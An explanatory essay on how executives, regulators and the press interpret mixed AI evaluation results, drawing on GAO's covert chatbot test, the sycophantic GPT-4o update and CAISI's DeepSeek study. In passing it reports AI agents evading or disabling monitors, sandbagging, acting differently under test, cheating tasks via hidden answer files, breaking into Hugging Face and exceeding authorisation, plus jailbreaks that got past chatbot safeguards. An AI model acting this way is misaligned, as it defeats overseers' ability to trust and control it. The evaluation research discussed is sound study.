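# How decision-makers use mixed evaluation results about AI capabilities and risks

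## Mixed evaluation results and the people who decide on them

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the systems do much of this testing, and a small group of outside organisations and government institutes does the rest. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on the results: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on.

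A company tests a model in many ways, and the findings are often mixed, meaning that together they support more than one conclusion about a capability or risk. Someone still has to decide what to do. A chief executive who wants to launch the model and a minister who wants to restrict it can often both find support in the same report without misquoting it.

### What the tests measure

Testers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, but what they look for varies.

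A capability test measures what an AI system can do when somebody tries to get the most out of it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several versions. In the simplest, a company compares a new model with one it already considers safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the company infers that it is safe too. Another version tests whether the model can supply a bottleneck skill, one that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm. The usual example is hands-on laboratory technique. The most ambitious version simulates a long stretch of the harmful project from end to end.

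That kind of simulation can also serve as a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with their other resources. Researchers give one group of novices the model, leave a second group with, say, only the internet, set both the same task and compare success rates. If a search engine explains something equally well, the model adds nothing, however alarming the transcript looks. Uplift also depends on who uses the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with a ladder in which a state laboratory starts with many rungs already in place and a novice with few, so the same model leaves them at very different heights.

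Tests of behaviour measure what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic asks whether a model's answer raises or lowers the chance that somebody gets hurt, and how badly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives examples for models that work on their own as agents: whether they attack infrastructure outside their task, hide obstacles from the user, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. A model can behave exactly as it was trained to and still be dangerous if it obediently helps a malicious user. Constant rule-breaking, on the other hand, may do little damage if the model is too weak.

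Testers also attack safeguards, the measures a developer uses to keep people from abusing a capability, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes red-teaming, in which researchers try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which AI agents try to evade or disable the monitors.

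Developers tie some of these tests to a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a company or government has said it will act. In a typical case, a company's framework states that a model able to help people with basic technical backgrounds build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, and the company then tests for that ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Because a threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, people argue most about mixed results that fall close to one.

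### Why a low score is harder to read than a high one

If a system completes a task in a fair test, it can do that task, but failure can have causes other than inability. The testers may have prompted the system badly or given it poor tools. The test may not measure what its name suggests. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a system's best performance. It covers the wording of prompts, extra training, and the harness or scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and tracks its progress. OpenAI notes in guidance on third-party evaluations that the choice of harness can determine whether a capability shows up at all. A model may complete a long task when the software saves its progress and lets it retry after an error, but fail every time without that help. Barnett and Thiergart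 (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount the starkest example, which is now old. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of software flaw) in a cybersecurity benchmark. After other researchers built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

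Evaluators have no established rule for when to stop trying to elicit a model's capabilities. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, offered early guidelines on elicitation and described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but never an upper one. The Frontier Model Forum is more hopeful, and says a company can establish that risk is low enough by showing that key bottlenecks would remain even if it shared the model widely.

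These positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the concern is human misuse, testers only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, not find the limit of its capabilities. So if a model performs poorly for a team with plenty of time, good tools and a version without safety training, that is decent evidence about what amateurs could do with it. It is weaker evidence about what a well-funded state could do, and weaker still about what a system might do on its own.

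Readers also misread strong results when they assume that a capability shown on one task extends to tasks that weren't tested. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) points out that a model's ability to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose experiment has failed.

### Four ways a report comes out mixed

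Sometimes tests disagree. For example, a model might beat specialists on a multiple-choice chemistry exam, while chemists who read its written plans reject nine in ten as unworkable. Two readers could then accurately cite conflicting results. CSIS describes a real case from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage task. Both findings can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different skills, but they support different decisions. Question format can also change a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats.

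A study can also be too small to be conclusive. Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory task with the model and 20 attempt it without, and 9 (45%) succeed in the first group and 5 (25%) in the second. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 points lower with the model to 49 points higher. This trial could accurately be reported as either "no significant uplift" or "success nearly doubled".

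The scoring method can also determine whether an AI agent reaches a company's threshold. Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks, solves 40 properly, passes another 25 by finding a hidden answer file, and fails 35. It scores 40% if the 25 count as failures, 65% if they count as successes, and 53% (40 out of 75) if they are excluded. With a threshold of 50%, the agent falls short under the first method and passes under the other two.

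METR (2026) got mixed results when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, and METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

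The remaining case is a capability behind a safeguard that partly works. For example, a model might be able to write a working attack on a known software flaw, with a filter that stops 95 of every 100 requests for one. Whoever drafts the launch memo will write that the filter blocks 95%. But if a user tries twenty wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the company might ban the account after the third. Whether 95% is good enough depends on facts that the filter test didn't measure, such as how many attempts a user gets.

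### What evaluators say about their own science

In 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who works on evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" and said that each step from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance.

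Developers say similar things. Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan's account of that post, adds that results can change with the order of the answer options, and that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test while failing to help the person who asked.

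The most common worry is evaluation awareness, meaning that models recognise tests and may act differently in them. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, since OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores kept some value for comparing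 models.

Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' biological capabilities, had agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. Under a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

None of these people propose ignoring the results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another evaluation nonprofit, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems aren't gaming their tasks to serve a long-term goal.

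### Who has to decide, and on what

Generally, a company's safety group judges whether the findings put a model over a threshold and which safeguards would reduce the risk. The chief executive weighs that judgement against the disadvantages of delay and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The board is less directly involved and mainly has to decide whether to trust management's interpretation of the findings. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to separate assessment teams from development teams and to make clear who is accountable for the decision.

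Decision-makers rarely apply a fixed rule to mixed results. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet graders gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wanted to know what number would have changed the decision.

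A government testing institute must instead decide what to examine with the time and access it gets, and what to tell ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share models. The public may first hear about its work from a politician. In October 2026, for example, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

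Ministers and legislators mostly write rules for models that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues say this puts them in an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Some legislators respond by increasing the supply of evidence. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators (CalMatters, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

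Expert panels decide what counts as established. The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It gives only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

### How many summaries lie in between

Hardly any of these people see a test firsthand. The tests produce transcripts, sometimes far more than a human team can read. When outside researchers investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, they had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, quoted him in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

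Testers turn transcripts into scores, and the company then publishes a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. System cards can give little detail about how the testers reached their results, according to NPR. Outside reviewers don't always examine the original transcripts either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. OpenAI likewise had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR cautioned readers against treating that evaluation as robust formal oversight.

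The route to a government can be even longer. A tester turns transcripts into a score and reports the score in a paper. The *International AI Safety Report* condenses the paper into part of a chapter, and the chapter into a few lines of an executive summary. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that the department updated in June 2026, condenses the report again for Australian readers. That makes five rounds of summary before anyone drafts a minister's briefing note. Each writer may have been careful, but a confidence interval or a sentence about how the testers scored cheating is easy to cut.

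## How supportive findings get selected on the way to a decision

Every summary leaves something out. That is fine unless the missing findings would have changed the conclusion, in which case the writer has used the evidence selectively. Suppose a chief executive accepts from a memo that a model is safe to release, then learns what the memo left out. If she no longer accepts the conclusion, or accepts it only with restrictions, the memo's writer used the evidence selectively.

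The criterion applies to a particular conclusion, not to a whole summary, because the same omission can be harmless to one claim and seriously mislead readers about another. For example, CSIS compared two biology studies. In one, a model helped non-experts write protocols, and in the other, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed laboratory work. A writer who concludes only that models help novices write protocols can leave out the second study, but one who concludes that models make a biological attack more likely has to include it. Omissions also add up, since five caveats that are each too minor to change a conclusion might together overturn it. A writer can also mention an unwelcome finding but discount it for a reason he would never apply to a welcome one.

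An official who leaves out an important sentence has used the evidence selectively, even if the cut was accidental. Leaving out something trivial doesn't count, even if it was deliberate. Because the criterion doesn't depend on motive, which hardly anyone can check, anyone with the full report can apply it.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In November 2026, a senator, four AI companies and much of the press drew on the same government report within about a day, but took different points from it.

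Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO worked on the question from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran its tests in the spring. It finished the report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), on 16 October and released it publicly on 18 November.

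According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested each platform once, without the developers' knowledge. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario in which an attacker wants to cause mass casualties with an explosive device, and the other two to one in which the attacker wants to cause economic harm through the electrical grid. GAO withheld the prompts and didn't disclose which platform produced which result.

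All four platforms supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, including targets, locations and methods, in less than 12 hours of testing each. The investigators first had to get past safeguards on all four, such as refusals and account suspensions. GAO then checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the device would detonate. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a platform overlooked, and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. Overall, GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

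GAO acknowledged limits on what the tests could establish. It agreed with Anthropic that they captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing platforms. It also acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators assembled the plans themselves from the platforms' answers, drawing on outside sources and their own experience. They modified some of the checks for safety reasons, didn't test every instruction and didn't assess whether an actual attack would succeed.

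Four successes in four tests show that such attempts can work, but not how often they do. If the tests were independent draws from one population of attempts, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 47% (because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05).

The most consequential limit concerns speed. GAO wrote in its summary that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about uplift is the part of the report that most directly suggests AI makes an attack easier. Yet GAO had no comparison group working with a search engine. When Anthropic raised this, GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. GAO measured the hours, but the weeks or months appear to be its judgement. That judgement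 may well be right, but GAO doesn't distinguish it from the measurement in the summary.

### What the senator, the companies and the press took from it

Hassan, who was about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and announced that one of her first hearings would cover AI risks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes her as saying that a terrorist can log on and leave within 12 hours with "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She added that a major AI-assisted attack was only a matter of time unless Congress acted.

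Her claims fare differently under the criterion. Her claim that determined people can get past the safeguards of popular products matches what GAO found, and no omitted caveat weakens it. (Her news release also mentioned that the platforms had refused at first.) Her claim about the playbook is more doubtful. Her listeners would probably picture a novice receiving a finished plan, and they would reconsider if they heard that professional investigators had put the plans together with help from other sources. The four tests also don't support "when, not if", because they provide no evidence about how many people would attempt such an attack or how many would succeed. Her call for stricter safety testing could rest on the first claim alone, so the selective parts of her statement added urgency that the proposal didn't strictly need.

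Anthropic selected in the other direction, though openly. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but added that it couldn't verify the details. It then focused on the test's lack of a baseline. This is a sound objection to any claim that Claude makes attackers more capable, but it doesn't address whether the safeguards worked. GAO had also suggested that the platforms could produce ideas that would be hard to find through basic research. Readers would be equally wrong to conclude from Anthropic's letter that the test had shown nothing or to expect an attack because of Hassan's statement.

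OpenAI welcomed the work but argued that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. OpenAI also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the prompts that had produced 325 responses, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and the newer model refused the prompts that had led to them.

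Three out of 325 is a little under 1%, so OpenAI could accurately say the safeguards held about 99% of the time in a test that GAO accurately describes as a failure. Walsh recalled that one company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers and a third got refusals, with others redirected to something safer. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said, but he pointed out that the investigators had still got what they were after. The share of conversations that ended in a refusal matters very little to somebody planning one attack. It is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users run into dangerous material, though these prompts came from investigators who were trying to find some.

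Google and SpaceXAI mostly emphasised that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters the same, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). This is a fair point about any six-month-old test, and it would change a conclusion about today's risk if someone independent had confirmed it. Only the companies vouched for the improvements.

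Press coverage mostly emphasized the failures. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) implied that the tests had a pass mark, which they didn't. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) stayed closer to GAO's wording and mentioned the safeguards in its headline. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, mentioned them only in the description beneath the headline, which said that the guardrails had failed.

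Dropped caveats are easiest to see when two versions of a story exist. Mascaro's (2026) early Associated Press story, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, left out GAO's statement that the details were not novel. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) shares much of the same text but includes that statement, along with GAO's next remarks about speed and unfamiliar ideas. The omitted paragraph is short, but it bears on the question the companies were disputing. Quoting only "not novel" would have been just as selective, because GAO immediately qualified it. Governments have dropped caveats in the same way with far worse results, most famously when US officials turned a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons into a public paper in 2002.

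Some reporting errors are not selective use. FedScoop reported that both plans to attack the grid involved drones, but GAO described one with a drone and one with firearms. No conclusion anyone drew from the test depends on this mistake.

### Choosing the number

The 99% figure is an example of choosing a metric, which is probably the easiest kind of selection to defend because every metric measures something real. Companies do this for both their rivals' models and their own. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time in tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact), which limits how often they could be wrong.

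Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first declines 70, answers 27 correctly and gets 3 wrong. The second declines 10, answers 63 correctly and gets 27 wrong. Someone who prefers the first model can report that it gave wrong answers to only 3% of questions, compared with 27% for the second, while someone who prefers the second can report that it answered 63% correctly, compared with 27% for the first. Among the questions each model did answer, the error rates are 10% and 30%, which still favours the first model, but by a factor of three rather than nine. A hospital and a search company could reasonably choose different models based on these numbers, so whoever picks a single measure for a memo is in effect choosing the model for its readers.

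OpenAI's launch of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how the choice of metric can decide a release. A week later, OpenAI published its own reconstruction of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. The company had made several changes to the model at once, including a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

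Before the launch, OpenAI's standard automated evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy as such, and OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well on its metrics. It launched, citing the positive signals from users. The model turned out to be noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and has called the launch "the wrong call".

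In this case, the decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but gave them less weight than the user data. The testers' complaint was vague, but it was the only available evidence of the actual problem. The user data couldn't show whether the model had become better or more flattering, because people tend to like being agreed with and either change could have produced a good score in the A/B test. The company had also trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to check the result.

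OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. That seems sensible, but it could also block sound models, a drawback the company doesn't discuss at length. Testers must often feel that something is slightly off about models that turn out to be fine, and nobody writes public accounts of those launches.

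### Choosing the comparison

Readers also need something to compare a number with. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce, evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. TechRepublic reports that it compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

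DeepSeek's models did worse than American models on most of what CAISI highlighted. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. In a test of whether an outsider could hijack an AI agent, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. On cybersecurity problems, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

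Other gaps were smaller. On a standard programming benchmark, DeepSeek scored 55%, compared with 63 to 67% for American systems. V3.1's answers echoed misleading Chinese government positions 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by more than 1,000% since January, which suggests that many people found them good enough for some purposes.

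Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI like DeepSeek is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results give him decent support in the case of a firm that wants to connect R1 to its email and let it act unsupervised. But CAISI tested only one Chinese company's models and compared them only with American ones. It included no French model and no Chinese model from another developer, so the results can't show whether the weaknesses are common to foreign models or specific to DeepSeek's.

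TechRepublic says CAISI ran the models from locally held weights (the files that make up a trained model) rather than through the companies' own services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. So the jailbreak comparison probably tested DeepSeek's models without company protections and some American models with them. That is a fair comparison for anyone who plans to download DeepSeek and run it, but a less fair one for judging how carefully each company protects its customers.

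CAISI's comparison followed from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the government to test frontier models from China. One of the programme's aims was to gauge the balance of international competition, and an evaluation with that purpose will naturally produce a table comparing American and Chinese models. This selection happened before anyone ran a test, which makes it harder to notice than a missing caveat.

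### Asking harder questions of unwelcome results

OpenAI reasonably asked GAO to trace every detail in the attack plans to its origin, but then offered its own replay with GPT-6 Astra as reassurance. Nobody outside the company had checked the replay. It also repeated requests that investigators had written for an older model, whereas an investigator who met a new refusal would have changed approach. GAO was inconsistent too, since it had experts verify the attack plans but gave its weeks-or-months estimate no comparable check.

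Uneven scrutiny can distort the outcome even when each check is easy to justify as good practice for a surprising result. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10% of harmless ones. A company that dislikes alarms accepts every reassuring result at once but repeats the test after every alarming one, and believes the alarm only if the second run confirms it. If the runs are independent, the company now catches 64% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8) instead of 80%, and its false alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%.

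A regulator might do the opposite, accepting every alarm and repeating only the reassuring tests in case the first run missed something. It would catch 96% of dangerous models but also raise a false alarm on 19% of harmless ones. Both organisations ran an honest test and did extra work to be sure, so each can say that its conclusion held up when checked again.

There can be good reasons to prefer one of these procedures. If a missed danger is much worse than a delayed launch, the regulator's rule may be right despite the many false alarms. The organisation should then adopt the rule openly and tell readers which rule produced its results. More often, people apply the extra scrutiny case by case, without noticing that they do it only when they dislike the answer. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades.

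### Findings that arrive late or not at all

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days looking for ways to break AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, organised the exercise with the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says the participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama model and an avatar generator from Synthesia, and company representatives attended. Participants also found that some risk categories in NIST's own framework were too vague to use.

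NIST never published the report, but its reasons are much less certain. Several unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. An unnamed participant suspected that political resistance to work on diversity kept the report from being published. A former NIST employee said it had already been "very difficult" to release similar studies under President Biden, which, if true, makes the change of government a weaker explanation. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The Decoder used "reportedly" in its headline, but its introduction referred to testing "that was suppressed", as though the matter were settled.

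The criterion for selective use is hard to apply to unpublished reports. When a report is published, anyone can put an omitted finding back and check whether the conclusion still holds. But officials elsewhere who decided to buy or approve one of these systems couldn't know that an unpublished finding had been left out. Most of the 139 methods may have been minor variations that developers fixed the following week, and a few might have changed somebody's decision, but readers can't tell.

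Withholding information can also be the responsible choice. Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its chatbot research, presumably because a report on how to obtain attack plans might help people who want them. GAO decided that silence would be like "putting your head in the sand", and published the findings without the prompts or the platforms' names. This protected the public, but it also meant that Anthropic couldn't check what GAO attributed to Claude. When details are withheld for safety, readers have to trust whoever withheld them, whether that is an auditor with an alarming result or a company with a reassuring one.

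With every model release, the developer decides which tests go into the system card, which is a less dramatic form of non-publication. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The outside evaluations came from a small, recurring group of organisations, some of them funded by the developers they help evaluate. These figures count only the evaluations that companies chose to cite. If a developer ran forty internal tests and reported thirty, a reader couldn't tell from the card whether the missing ten were redundant or worrying.

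### Tests designed to be noticed

Selection can also begin with the choice of what to test. At an event in Washington, Wei (2025), of the think tank RAND, presented *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, slides by his colleague Ella Guest that advise evaluators on how to influence policy. His first recommendation was to ask whether demonstrating a capability would "activate policymaker attention and action". Evaluators might therefore test capabilities that aren't the most concerning in isolation, because they connect to something policymakers already worry about or to a tool they already have, such as export controls.

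Wei had reasonable grounds for this advice, and it would be unfair to call it a recipe for scaremongering. A finding that no official can act on may do little good, and a minister may have only a minute to read a one-page summary. Wei also told evaluators to connect each score to a concrete account of how harm would happen, because policymakers can learn very little from a bare number. He also had reason to worry about false reassurance. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, officials who compare it with its predecessor may never notice how much the danger has grown overall.

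Still, if many evaluators follow this advice, it affects what policymakers see. Suppose a model could be tested for twenty capabilities, and evaluators with limited budgets test only the five that would most alarm a minister. Even if every test is accurate, the minister learns nothing about the other fifteen, some of which might matter more, and he may mistake the results for a general survey of the risks.

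Hassan's request to GAO was somewhat like this. She asked how people could misuse AI, so GAO looked for ways to do it. When OpenAI complained that the report didn't distinguish its model's contribution clearly enough, GAO answered that the report's purpose was to examine how commercially available AI could serve malicious ends. That answer is adequate for that purpose, and it also explains why the report describes failures much better than it shows how often things went right.

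Companies also select supportive findings. A developer that wants to show a new model is no more dangerous than an old one can choose a benchmark on which both do badly. The result will be true and short enough to fit in a sentence, and it won't attract much attention, which is what the developer wants.

### When the bad news wins

Unfavourable findings do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In the company's own tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to read those results generously, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and another incident would have been unusually damaging. An outsider can't tell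 whether the findings prevailed because they were strong or because the circumstances had temporarily made caution the more comfortable choice.

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

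They then searched for what the companies had done in response. They counted only specific and proportionate mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

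The 86% is better read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, at least for the findings in this sample. A company counts as not having responded even if it quietly fixed a problem without saying who had found it, or changed its next model in several ways and described the changes only in general terms. A headline saying that companies ignored 86% of safety warnings would therefore fail the criterion. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. That is still an uncomfortable result for the companies, because nobody can verify a fix that they can't trace back to a warning, and developers had 179 chances to take credit for acting on outside advice.

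The reverse reading is also wrong. A company could cite the 25 findings that led to a documented response as proof that it listens to outside evaluators. Those findings would be real, but the company would have to leave out the other 154 to persuade anyone.

### Motive and frequency

Most of the cases above are poor evidence of how common selective use is, because they became public through a failed launch, a journalist's source, or a politician's speech about a report that anyone could download. Outsiders don't hear about it when a minister's adviser drops a caveat from a briefing that never leaks, or when the adviser keeps the caveat in and the minister reads it. The known examples therefore can't show whether selection is the rule or the exception. The Belfer Center's study comes closest to providing a full set of cases to count against, but it measures how companies respond to findings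 in public, not how anyone weighs them in private.

Motives are even harder to establish. GAO finished its chatbot report 33 days before the public saw it, and in between, the midterm elections gave Hassan's party control of both chambers. Someone who distrusts her could read a political motive into the delay, and someone else could answer that a politician seeking votes would have wanted an alarming report out before election day, but both would be guessing. People may drop a caveat because they want to mislead, because they have a word limit, or because they sincerely believe it doesn't matter. They may also drop it because of their values. An official who thinks a missed attack is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary law will find some caveats irrelevant that a company's lawyer finds decisive, even if both read the evidence correctly.

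## What experiments show about how officials read mixed evidence

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Psychologists distinguish readers with an accuracy goal, who want the right answer, from readers with a directional goal, who want a particular answer. A closely related habit is biased assimilation, in which people readily accept findings they like and search for faults in ones they dislike. Either habit could lead a company to rerun only the tests with alarming results, or a regulator to rerun only those with reassuring results.

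The experiments on people come from fields other than AI, such as schools, elder care, foreign aid and the death penalty, so applying their results to decisions about AI is an inference. The most recent experiments test how AI agents read evidence, but that evidence is also about subjects other than AI.

### The death penalty experiment

In a classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two purported studies of whether capital punishment deters murder. Some of the students favoured capital punishment and others opposed it. Each student received one study that seemed to confirm what they already believed and one that seemed to contradict it.

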